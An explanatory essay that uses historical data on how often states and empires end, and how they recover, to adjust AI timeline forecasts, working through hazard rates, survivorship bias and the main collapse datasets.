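# Societal collapse in history: what it implies for AI timelines and for recovery

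## Collapse, base rates and AI timelines: what the terms mean

Societal collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's political, economic or technical organization. Archaeologists and historians know it best from ancient cases, such as the Roman Empire in the west and the palace kingdoms of Bronze Age Greece. An AI timeline is a probability distribution for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Collapse matters to AI timelines because advanced AI depends on years of steady operation by laboratories, chip factories and power grids, and on the states that protect them. History is the obvious place to learn how often such work is interrupted.

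Many published timelines deliberately exclude interruptions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption." The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey with the same instruction, in which respondents could pick any year from 2012 onwards. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. These dates assume that no great war, depression or pandemic stops research, so a forecast for the actual world also has to include the probability of those events.

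The 2023 survey offers weak evidence of how much that might matter. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when every occupation would become fully automatable, without the instruction about disruption, and the 50% date moved to 2116, nearly seventy years later. They mention expected disruption as one possible reason, but also note that respondents had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that some may have pictured physical work, or adoption instead of feasibility. Disruption alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

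### What counts as a collapse

A count of collapses means little until the person counting explains what qualifies. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter wrote the definition that other scholars cite most. For Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity." Complexity here covers such things as social ranks, specialized occupations, central control, trade, the flow of information and the size of the territory under one government. Tainter attaches a condition to each part of the phrase:

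- "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations.
- "Rapid" means no more than a few decades.
- "Significant" means a substantial loss of political and social structure. Tainter files smaller or slower losses under weakness and decline.

These conditions decide which cases enter a count. Tainter leaves out the Carolingian Empire, which broke up in the ninth century, as "merely an unsuccessful attempt at empire building," though a list of every state that ever ended would include it. The time limit is a bigger problem. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay that proposes a rival theory, objects that many of Tainter's own examples took centuries. The objection is reasonable even for Rome. The western decline that Tainter describes lasted about eighty years after the empire's final division in 395, and the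 strains began long before that.

Other definitions of collapse include different events, and Middleton (2017) compares several in *Introducing Collapse*. The geographer Jared Diamond defines collapse mainly by a drastic fall in population, whereas Tainter treats population loss as at most a consequence. Middleton points out that the states of medieval Europe survived the Black Death, so it was an enormous event measured by deaths but a very small one measured by failed governments. Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield define collapse as large-scale transformation, without a time limit. Middleton replies that this definition might include the founding of the Roman Empire or votes for women in Britain.

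*What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, an article from the University of British Columbia, proposes treating collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of the capacity to carry out basic functions. This definition comes closest to what an AI forecaster needs, because AI development depends on particular capacities. For the same reason, the definition at the head of this section is wider than Tainter's and includes lasting economic or technical loss even where the political order survives.

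### Three endings compared

In 1644 a rebel army took Beijing from the Ming dynasty, and the emperor hanged himself. Within weeks the Manchu armies of the Qing held the city. The fighting lasted decades and killed a great many people, but the Qing kept the Ming ministries and the examinations that selected officials, and came to rule a larger empire. This was a *state termination*, the end of a state as a political unit by conquest, takeover, breakup or collapse. Most of the society often survives a state termination, as it did here. By Tainter's test China did not collapse, because it kept its level of organization under new rulers.

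The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, ending central planning and one-party rule, and Russia's output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s. The successor states kept their cities, schools and power grids, and Russia kept a nuclear arsenal. Whether this was a collapse depends on what one measures. Central control and a large territory under one government, both on Tainter's list of signs, disappeared quickly, but specialized work and mass education survived. Scholars also disagree about the cause. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, places the Soviet case among collapses through competition, though he doubts such explanations in general, because societies meet rivals throughout their history and usually survive them. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, cite Douglas Reynolds, who blames the rising cost of producing oil.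 Which cause a forecaster accepts affects which present-day states they would treat as similar.

A state can take a long time to collapse, as the western Roman Empire did. In the third century, civil wars, economic trouble, invasions and plague nearly broke the whole empire apart, until Diocletian and Constantine restored order for a time. This was a *crisis*, a period of high social and political stress that may or may not end in collapse. The western half later lost province after province, and its last emperor fell from power in 476. Middleton argues that the western political system collapsed but Roman civilization did not, because the people who inherited it kept reusing and changing it. The eastern half lasted nearly a thousand years longer.

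In parts of the west, especially Britain, people also stopped making wheel-thrown pottery and building in mortared stone for generations. A *regression* is a society's loss of a capacity, whether or not its state ends. Tainter describes a more severe regression in Mycenaean Greece. After about 1200 BC the palaces burned, writing disappeared, and the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century to 40 in the eleventh. Political collapse does not always bring such losses. China lost its unity for five and a half centuries after the Western Zhou kingdom fell in 771 BC, but Confucius and the rival schools of classical Chinese philosophy worked during that period.

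For AI, regression and state termination can occur independently. A lasting loss of the most advanced chip factories could delay research while every government stayed in place, and a change of regime might barely slow a laboratory. The broadest useful term is therefore *disruption*, meaning any event large enough to slow or stop AI development, whether or not it is a collapse.

*Recovery* means the return of a named quantity, such as population, output, institutions or technology, to its earlier level. Unless the quantity is named, a recovery can't be dated. Tainter puts the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom at 2181 BC and the first return of order and unity at 2131 BC, but local rulers kept some independence until about 1870 BC. Recovery therefore took fifty years or three centuries, depending on the measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise require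 anyone studying a collapse that AI might cause to state which of society's functions they mean, how far each has declined and when they would consider it restored. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible; a society may stay reduced for centuries and still recover.

### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate. A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in that set, per unit of time or per case. Grace and colleagues list reasoning from reference classes among several "noisy methods" for judging the future of AI, and much of the noise comes from the choice of class. Someone estimating the risk of collapse for a present-day great power could use every state since the Bronze Age, industrial states since 1900, or only states with nuclear weapons, of which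 one, the Soviet Union, has ended. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar to the one being forecast but leaves almost no events to count.

The *hazard rate*, written *h*, is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest estimate divides the number of events by the number of years in which they could have happened. For example, if a group of states existed for a combined 500 years and five of them ended, the hazard rate is 0.01, or 1% a year. Historians' datasets of state lifespans provide these counts.

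Suppose the hazard never changes. Split a period of *t* years into *n* short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the steps shrink, the product approaches

S(t) = exp(−ht)

where S(t) is the probability that the event has still not happened after *t* years. With *h* = 0.01, S(10) is about 0.905, so the chance of at least one event within ten years is 9.5%. Over fifty years it is 39%, well short of the 50% that simple addition would suggest, because the event cannot end a state that has already ended. The average wait is 1/*h*, or a hundred years.

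If the hazard is constant, an old state is no more likely to end next year than a young one. But the hazard may rise or fall with age. Tainter's theory is that societies add layers of organization to solve problems, and that each layer eventually brings a smaller return than the one before, which implies that the hazard should rise. Roman discusses Lindy's Law, the idea that the longer a thing has lasted, the longer it will probably go on, which implies a falling hazard. He also describes an argument by J. R. Gott that needs no reference class. Gott assumed only that we are not observing humanity at a special moment in its history, and concluded with 95% confidence that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Roman considers ranges that wide to be of little use, which seems right for a forecast covering the next few decades.

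The hazard for a single state also does not show whether states fail separately or together. A *common shock* is an event that hits many societies at once. *Global integration* is the dependence of distant societies on one another through trade, finance, energy, information and supply chains. It may spread common shocks or help societies absorb them.

### AI timelines and their milestones

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). Three years earlier, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve such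 problems.

AI forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different milestones. *Advanced AI* here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research, but few forecasters use exactly that milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of specialists and proven forecasters,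 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, fall 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major negative disruption to science | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
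| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Work goes as fast as is technically feasible | 50% by November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |

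A forecast's conditions matter as much as its milestones. LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so a forecaster who gave the median answer for both the date and the chance of AGI this century would put about 40% on AGI by 2050. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, so their forecast would no longer apply if governments or companies adopted the industry-wide pause they urge in the same post.

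The forecasts also differ because new evidence appeared between them. LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May. Lifland and colleagues shortened their dates in November, mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's dates are too late, though eighteen months of errors cannot show how late a forecast for 2050 is.

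The shorter the AI timeline, the less any historical rate of collapse can change it. At a hazard of 1% a year, a milestone one year away has about a 1% chance of being interrupted, and one 24 years away has about a 21% chance. Combining a whole timeline with a hazard takes more than one such calculation.

### Two questions and the order of work

The history of societal collapse bears on two questions. The first, arrival, is when AI will reach a specified milestone, allowing for disruptions. The second, recovery, is whether a specified quantity would return to its earlier level after a disruption, including one caused by AI, and how long that would take. A short timeline makes history matter less for arrival but not for recovery, because AI-caused disruptions become possible only once capable AI exists.

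A forecast that answers both goes through these steps:

1. Name the AI milestone and write down the timeline with its conditions.
2. Decide which events would slow or stop the work, and where they would have to strike.
3. Choose a reference class and divide the events by the years at risk.
4. Correct the counts for gaps and biases in the historical record.
5. Add modern disruptions that ended no state, with their frequency and length.
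6. Adjust the rates for global integration and common shocks.
7. Combine the adjusted hazard with the timeline.
8. Measure how long past societies took to regain the named quantity.
9. Adjust that estimate for a disruption that AI causes.

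## How often states have ended: the datasets and the rates they give

Estimating a hazard rate from history requires a list of states with their start and end dates. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) used data from Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who charted the growth and decline of ancient empires in the 1970s. The data covered 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, from Old Kingdom Egypt to the Western Turks. Arbesman found that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard rate produces, with a mean of about 220 years.

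A mean of 220 years gives a hazard of *h* = 1/220, or about 0.45% a year. The survival formula turns this into the chance that an empire ends within a given period:

- within ten years, 1 − exp(−10/220) = 4.4%
- within fifty years, 1 − exp(−50/220) = 20%

Dividing the number of endings by the total years the empires lasted gives nearly the same rate. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* includes Arbesman's full table, and the durations in it add up to about 8,830 years. Forty-one endings in that time is about 0.46% a year.

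The rate is based on only 41 endings, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.33% to 0.60% a year, and the ten-year risk from 3% to 6%. The estimate also depends heavily on a few long-lived empires. Elam (1,000 years) and Parthia (700 years) supply almost a fifth of all the years in the table, and without them the rate would rise to 0.55%.

### What a constant hazard implies

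The exponential distribution is *memoryless*, which means that the time a thing has already lasted has no bearing on how much longer it will last. If *T* is an empire's lifespan and the empire has already reached age *s*, the chance that it survives another *t* years is

P(T > s + t, given T > s) = exp(−h(s + t)) / exp(−hs) = exp(−ht)

The age *s* cancels out, so at Arbesman's rate a twenty-year-old empire and a six-hundred-year-old one both have a 4.4% chance of ending in the next decade and an average of 220 years left. If this is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know how old a state is or settle when it began.

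Arbesman accepted that more complicated formulas would describe the data more precisely, but preferred one with a single number to estimate. With a mean of 215 years, a constant hazard would end about eight of the 41 empires before their fiftieth year, but only one, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, has a recorded duration below fifty years. This may be partly because Taagepera's table dates each empire from its "adulthood", which a state that failed early would never have reached. The table also gives Byzantium only 350 years, although Constantinople fell in 1453, so the durations look more like periods of great power than the full lives of states.

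Over the three and a half millennia in the Discover analysis, later empires tended to be slightly shorter-lived. The correlation between an empire's date and its duration was −0.23, so date accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

### Larger lists of empires

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated Arbesman's test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using data that economists had collected to study how empires affect trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years, or 277 without the few empires that lasted more than 1,500 years. That is a hazard of 0.34% to 0.36% a year, or a chance of ending of about 3.3% to 3.5% over ten years and 15% to 17% over fifty. With 168 endings, the range due to chance is narrower than Arbesman's, at about 0.29% to 0.39% a year, and overlaps the lower part of it.

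Ciliberti checked whether the distribution was exponential. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, and here they were 310 and 298 years. The median should be 0.69 times the mean, or 207 years, and it was 210. He also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical distributions. The p-value was 0.71, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting the theory. Ciliberti notes that a high p-value doesn't prove the distribution is exponential. The standard test is also lenient here, because he set the theoretical curve's mean from the same data. The ratio of median to mean is probably better evidence, because it shows that the list doesn't have too few short-lived states. It includes the Third Reich, the First Mexican Empire and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, which each lasted only a few years.

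Ciliberti also asked whether empires give any warning before they end. He estimated size by counting how many of today's countries each empire covered at each stage of its life. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended. Those that lasted longer shrank somewhat over the last fifth of their lives. The average empire was still close to its usual size when it fell, so forecasters who waited for lost territory before raising their estimate of the risk would miss many endings. Ciliberti infers from this that large empires more often fall to rare outside shocks, such as invasions or climate crises, but curves of average size contain no information about causes.

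Harper also found a constant rate in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, an analysis of 87 agrarian civilizations from 3000 BC to AD 1000. He borrowed his method from population biology, where members of a "Type II" species, such as the house sparrow, die at the same rate at every age. He fitted a hazard of 0.35% a year. He gives the half-life of a civilization as about 82 years, but his rate implies ln 2 / 0.0035, or 198 years, and the longer figure is the better one to use. His fitted curve also starts at 107 civilizations instead of 87. For the curve to pass through 87, almost none of them could have ended in their first 58 years. Arbesman's table has the same shortage of early endings.

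Harper has also published the opposite result. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports a "Type I" pattern for civilizations of the same period, in which the risk rises with age as it does in humans. Since one researcher has reached both results, the evidence for either pattern is probably not strong.

The fullest argument that civilizations don't age is a 2023 chapter by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, "The Lifespan of Civilizations: Do Societies 'Age', or is Collapse Just Bad Luck?" Sivadas reports in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Sandberg extended Arbesman's test to other datasets of civilizations and again found an exponential distribution. According to Harper's summary of the chapter, Sandberg also thinks a civilization's risk may increase over time because it changes the environment it depends on, even though nothing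 in it wears out with age. A forecaster has to treat this case like aging, because the hazard rises in both.

A good exponential fit also can't show that each state's risk of ending is constant. Suppose that half of all new states are fragile, with a hazard of 1% a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.2%. The average hazard at the start is 0.6%. After two hundred years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.33%, although no state's own hazard has changed. If each state also became more fragile with age, the two effects could cancel, and the pooled lifespans would look exponential. The rate from such a list is an average that applies to a state about which the forecaster knows nothing else.

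### A risk that rises for two centuries

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in a larger body of data. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two hundred years after it formed and then leveled off. This pattern appeared both in 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from the MOROS ("Mortality of States") dataset and in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of historical societies.

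Their method, survival analysis, comes from the study of death in organisms and failure in machines. For each age, the researcher counts how many states reached it and how many of those ended soon afterwards. If 300 states reached the age of one hundred and 12 of them ended in the next ten years, the hazard at that age would be 12 / (300 × 10), or 0.4% a year. Doing this at every age gives a hazard *h*(*a*) that may change with age *a*, and the survival formula becomes

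S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where *H*(*t*) is the sum of the yearly hazards from formation to age *t*. When the hazard is constant, *H*(*t*) is just *ht*, the case that Arbesman assumed. Sandberg works through the alternatives in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. A hazard that grows or shrinks as a power of time produces what statisticians call a Weibull distribution. A hazard that climbs from one level to a higher one produces two exponential stretches joined by a bend, or "knee", which is close to the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues report.

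A state's yearly risk of ending stops rising at about two hundred years, and from then on the state behaves like one of Arbesman's memoryless empires. The headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) could mislead readers into thinking that states expire at that age. Washington State University's account of the study contrasts the leveling off with human death rates, which double about every six or seven years. In the passage that Resilience quotes, Scheffer and colleagues describe the effect more modestly, as "some benefit of youth in terms of survival chances" that fades over the first two centuries.

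Scheffer and colleagues call their result the first quantitative support for the idea that states become less resilient with time. They suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible mechanisms. The rise in risk over the first two centuries fits Tainter's theory of diminishing returns, but the plateau afterwards fits it less well, because the theory gives no reason for returns to stop diminishing then.

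Luke Kemp, who built MOROS and worked on the study, describes some of its checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Historians often disagree about when a state began or ended, so the team used both early and late estimates. They also removed dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived because families die out or quarrel over succession, and the rise in risk with age remained.

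*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that extract resources from a population in a defined territory and impose rules on it. To be included, a state had to govern more than one city and have a formal apparatus that didn't depend on one ruler's charisma. Kemp and an assistant merged Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires and a database of states since 1815, then added cases from specialist works on China and Korea. They left out thirty polities with doubtful statehood or dates, including Elam and Venice, two of the longest-lived on Ciliberti's list. A later version of MOROS has more than 440 states and runs to 2021.

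The endings in MOROS include full collapses of government and economy, but also a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne and Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp lists separating true collapses from changes of elite as future work. MOROS therefore gives rates of state termination, and the rate of collapse must be lower by an unknown factor.

### Did young states survive, or did the failures vanish?

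Young states may look safer than they were because early failures are missing from the datasets. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state which failed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classified it as an uprising or an interlude, as many do with the eleven years of the English Commonwealth. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled at hundred-year intervals, so a state that began and ended between two sampling dates was included only if someone deliberately added it.

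Wand put this into a simple model. True lifespans follow a constant hazard λₛ, and the chance that a state of age *t* enters the dataset is 1 − exp(−λₚ*t*), which is near zero for a brief state and approaches one for a long-lived one. The recorded lifespans should then follow the product of the two:

f(t) ∝ exp(−λₛt) × (1 − exp(−λₚt))

This curve rises from zero to a peak near two hundred years and then declines, much as the recorded lifespans do. Wand compared it with the rising-risk model of Scheffer and colleagues using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. On MOROS the scores differed by about 1.1, which is negligible. On Seshat the rising-risk model did somewhat better, though Wand considers his own still reasonable there. He doesn't claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues. They wrote that their selection was biased against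 areas with poorly documented states.

Ciliberti's data give some support to Wand's explanation. If the risk of ending rose in a straight line for two hundred years and then stayed level, with a mean lifespan of 220 years, the median would be about 190 years, or 0.87 of the mean. In Ciliberti's list, which includes states that lasted only a few years, the median is 0.70 of the mean, almost exactly what a constant risk would produce. However, the two lists define their units differently. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately, and such choices can change the shape of the curve.

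More important for forecasting, both explanations imply that one divided by the mean lifespan understates the risk to an established state. In the rising-risk model, the safe early years lengthen the average life, so the risk must level off above 1/mean. In Wand's model, the failures missing from the data raise the average. The mean of his curve is 1/λₛ + 1/(λₛ + λₚ), while the true mean lifespan is 1/λₛ.

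### A young state and an old one

Three illustrative models that all produce a recorded mean of 220 years show how much the shape matters. Their parameters are not the ones that Wand or Scheffer and colleagues fitted.

- A constant hazard with a complete list gives 0.45% a year at every age.
- A constant hazard with missing failures gives a higher rate. Suppose that historians record 39% of the states that last fifty years and 63% of those that last a century. The true hazard is then about 0.63% a year.
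- A hazard that rises in a straight line from zero at formation must reach about 0.76% a year at age two hundred, and stay there, for the mean to be 220.

The table applies them to states aged 20, 77 and 237 years. The last two matter for AI because they are the ages in 2026 of the People's Republic of China, founded in 1949, and the United States, counted from 1789, when its present constitution took effect.

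| Age of the state | Period | Constant hazard, complete list | Constant hazard, early failures missing | Hazard rises for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | next 10 years | 4.4% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 years | next 50 years | 20% | 27% | 8% |
| 77 years | next 10 years | 4.4% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 77 years | next 50 years | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| 237 years | next 10 years | 4.4% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
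| 237 years | next 50 years | 20% | 27% | 32% |

The models' estimates of ten-year risk differ by a factor of nearly seven for the twenty-year-old state, but by less than two for an old state. Someone estimating the risk to the United States can therefore use a range of roughly 4% to 7% per decade without resolving most of the disagreement about aging, though this range doesn't account for how the country differs from a premodern empire. The estimate for China depends more on how risk changes with age, and also on whether the forecaster counts the People's Republic as a new state or as the latest government of a very old one. In the rising-risk model, treating it as an old state would more than double its ten-year risk, from 3.1% to 7.3%.

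These percentages are the chances that a state ends in the datasets' broad sense, which includes takeovers that leave most institutions in place.

### Crises, and why they give no yearly rate

Some researchers study crises instead of lifespans. CrisisDB, a database within the Seshat project, records past crises and what followed each one. Daniel Hoyer and colleagues described 168 of them in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way*, a 2024 preprint whose published version appeared in December 2025. (Ciliberti's list also has 168 empires, by coincidence.) The median crisis in the preprint lasted 22 years. The consequences varied widely, and Hoyer and colleagues found them largely unpredictable.

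How often a crisis ends in collapse depends on what counts as a collapse. One reader of the preprint puts the share at about 5%, or roughly eight crises, while Hoyer and colleagues stress severe outcomes in a 2026 policy brief. Both can be right, because a civil war that kills a large part of the population is a severe outcome but not a collapse if the state and economy recover their organization within a generation. With only about eight cases, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 9% through chance alone, and reclassifying three or four doubtful ones would change the estimate by nearly half. The 5% is best used as a rough guide until someone publishes a count with a stated definition.

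Even a precise share would be a probability per crisis. Every case in CrisisDB is a crisis, so the data contain no count of the years in which states were at peace. A yearly rate needs those years in the denominator:

collapses per year = crises per year × probability that a crisis ends in collapse

CrisisDB supplies only the last term, the share of crises that end in collapse, so the rate of crises has to come from elsewhere. Peter Turchin, a founder of the Seshat project, and his colleagues describe cycles of stability and disorder that last between 100 and 300 years, according to Resilience. If each cycle brought one crisis, a state would enter a crisis with a probability of about 0.3% to 1% a year. Multiplying by 5% gives a collapse rate of roughly 0.02% to 0.05% a year, or one collapse in every 2,000 to 6,000 years of a state's existence. That is about ten to thirty times lower than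 Arbesman's rate for the end of an empire. One would expect a large gap if most terminations were conquests and changes of rulers. Both inputs are uncertain, however, and historians are likely to record the worse crises, which would make 5% too high for crises in general.

The per-crisis figure is most useful to someone who believes that a particular country is already in a crisis, because the 5% then applies without any estimate of how often crises begin. Spread evenly over 22 years, it comes to about 0.23% a year. The length of the crisis may matter more to an AI forecast than the chance of collapse, since unrest could dominate a country's budgets and politics for two decades without ending its state. CrisisDB doesn't measure how much that would slow a laboratory.

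Kemp cites CrisisDB in support of the aging result because the polities in it lasted 201 years on average, close to the age at which the risk levels off in MOROS. This is weak evidence of aging, because an average lifespan doesn't show how risk changes with age. A constant hazard of 0.5% a year would also produce an average lifespan of 200 years.

The table below compares the datasets. The rates come from states that were all or mostly premodern, so they are a starting point for forecasts about today's states but need correction first.

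| Dataset | Event counted | Cases | Rate | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera's empires, in Arbesman's analysis | End of an ancient empire's time as a large power | 41 | 0.45% a year, constant | A simple first estimate when the age of the state is unknown |
| Trade economists' list, in Ciliberti's analysis | End of an empire, with each Chinese dynasty separate | 168 | 0.34% a year, constant | The same, with less noise and more short-lived cases |
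| Kemp's 2019 list, in Harper's analysis | End of an agrarian civilization | 87 | 0.35% a year, constant | A rough check on the other constant rates |
| MOROS, in the analysis by Scheffer and colleagues | State termination, from collapse to a change of ruling elite | 324 | Rises for about 200 years, then levels off | Adjusting for a state's age, if the benefit of youth is real |
| Seshat, in the same analysis | End of a polity | 291 | Same shape as MOROS | A check on MOROS, with weak coverage of short-lived states |
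| CrisisDB, Hoyer and colleagues | A period of crisis, whatever followed | 168 | No yearly rate; perhaps 5% of crises end in collapse | Estimating outcomes and length once a crisis has begun |

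## Whether the record of collapse can be trusted

Arbesman's rate of 0.45% a year depends on which events historians and dataset builders counted as endings and what they recorded where no evidence survived. Some of these choices raise the rate and others lower it, so a forecaster has to check each one.

### What counts as an ending

State crises have at least four kinds of outcome, according to *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024), which compares five bodies of research on them. Reform resolves a crisis through relatively peaceful change. Entrenchment leaves the existing elite in charge, with a firmer grip on the state. In a breakdown, conflict becomes long, violent and divisive. Collapse brings extensive depopulation and the loss of state functions, and sometimes the loss of a culture. Lists of state endings mix these outcomes. MOROS, for example, counts a change of dynasty alongside full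 collapses.

More than 3 million people died of disease, famine or violence during the French Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century, according to *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). The Valois dynasty ended in 1589, when an assassin killed Henry III, but the kingdom continued under the Bourbons. This ending therefore appears in a list of dynasties but not in a list of states. Neither list measures the decades of war, which would matter most for whether research could have continued.

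Scholars also apply the categories differently to different periods. Hartley notes that scholars of ancient states often regard entrenchment as a success because the state survived, while scholars of modern states tend to treat it as a step towards breakdown. Comparing ancient and modern rates can therefore make modern states look more fragile than they are.

Tainter, as Hartley explains, separated states that lost power to a competitor from wider collapses in which no rival was strong enough to fill the gap. A forecaster can apply this distinction by checking whether another government controlled most of the territory within a generation of each ending and, if one did, removing the event from the count of collapses as a takeover. In 1984 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew set a stricter test, which required the end of the central administration, the traditional elite and the centralized economy,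 along with a shift in settlement and a fall in population. Either test excludes some endings, which lowers the rate of collapse.

Disputed dates usually cause a smaller error. If historians placed the start of every state twenty years too late, a true average lifespan of 240 years would appear as 220, and the hazard would appear to be 0.45% a year instead of 0.42%. The treatment of one long-lived state can change the rate almost as much. Counting Byzantium from the division of the Roman Empire in 395 to its fall in 1453 would add about 700 years to Taagepera's total and lower the rate from 0.46% to 0.43%.

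The choice of which states to include can matter more. Kemp puts the average life of a state at 326 years but that of the largest states at only 155, according to the Kirkus review of his 2025 book, *Goliath's Curse*. These figures imply that a state has a 0.31% chance of ending each year, and one of the largest states a 0.65% chance. Large states may be more fragile, but a minimum size for inclusion can produce part of the difference by itself. For example, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) tested a simulation of Old World history against a century-by-century map of states larger than 200,000 square kilometers. A state that lost enough land would vanish from such a map even if its government survived. Ciliberti found that the average empire was still close to its usual size when it fell, so this effect is probably modest, but it means that 0.65%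 likely overestimates how often the governments of large states end.

### Gaps that someone filled in

In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, including several of the people who built Seshat, reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods, who punish wrongdoing, appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people. They retracted the study two years later. It was not about collapse, but it used the same databank, and anyone who counts collapses can make the same mistake.

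Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the study's data and code. Seshat's researchers had marked 490 of the 801 observations (61%) as "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code turned all of these into known absences of moralizing gods, which the published study did not mention. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had a recorded absence of moralizing gods before the first recorded belief in them.

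This mattered because the unknown cases were mostly small societies without writing. Seshat's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence, so the beliefs tended to enter the record when someone arrived who could write them down. In Hawai'i, for example, they entered it when Europeans landed, although studies of Polynesian religion suggest that such beliefs were much older. In six of the twelve regions, the first record coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. The study also gave conquered regions the characteristics of the empires that took them, so the recorded population of the Deccan in India rose from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century, just before moralizing gods first appeared there in the data.

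Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis with three standard treatments of missing data: dropping the unknown cases, filling them by sampling from the known ones, and giving presence and absence equal odds. In each version, moralizing gods were likely in societies far smaller than the original threshold. They also repeated the study's comparison of how fast societies grew in complexity before and after the gods appeared. Moving each first appearance back by a century was enough to reverse the result, and they estimated that the beliefs probably arose about 960 years before the first record. However, when they left out the six regions with conquerors or missionaries, the original comparison showed no significant difference.

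Researchers still disagree about whether complex societies came before moralizing gods. Retraction Watch reported that Whitehouse's team withdrew the study after their own reanalysis weakened its conclusions. But *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), by Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, used a larger version of the databank and a more direct test of cause, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. Six of the fifteen critics work on a rival database of religious history. The criticism of the method still holds, because the retracted result depended on treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence.

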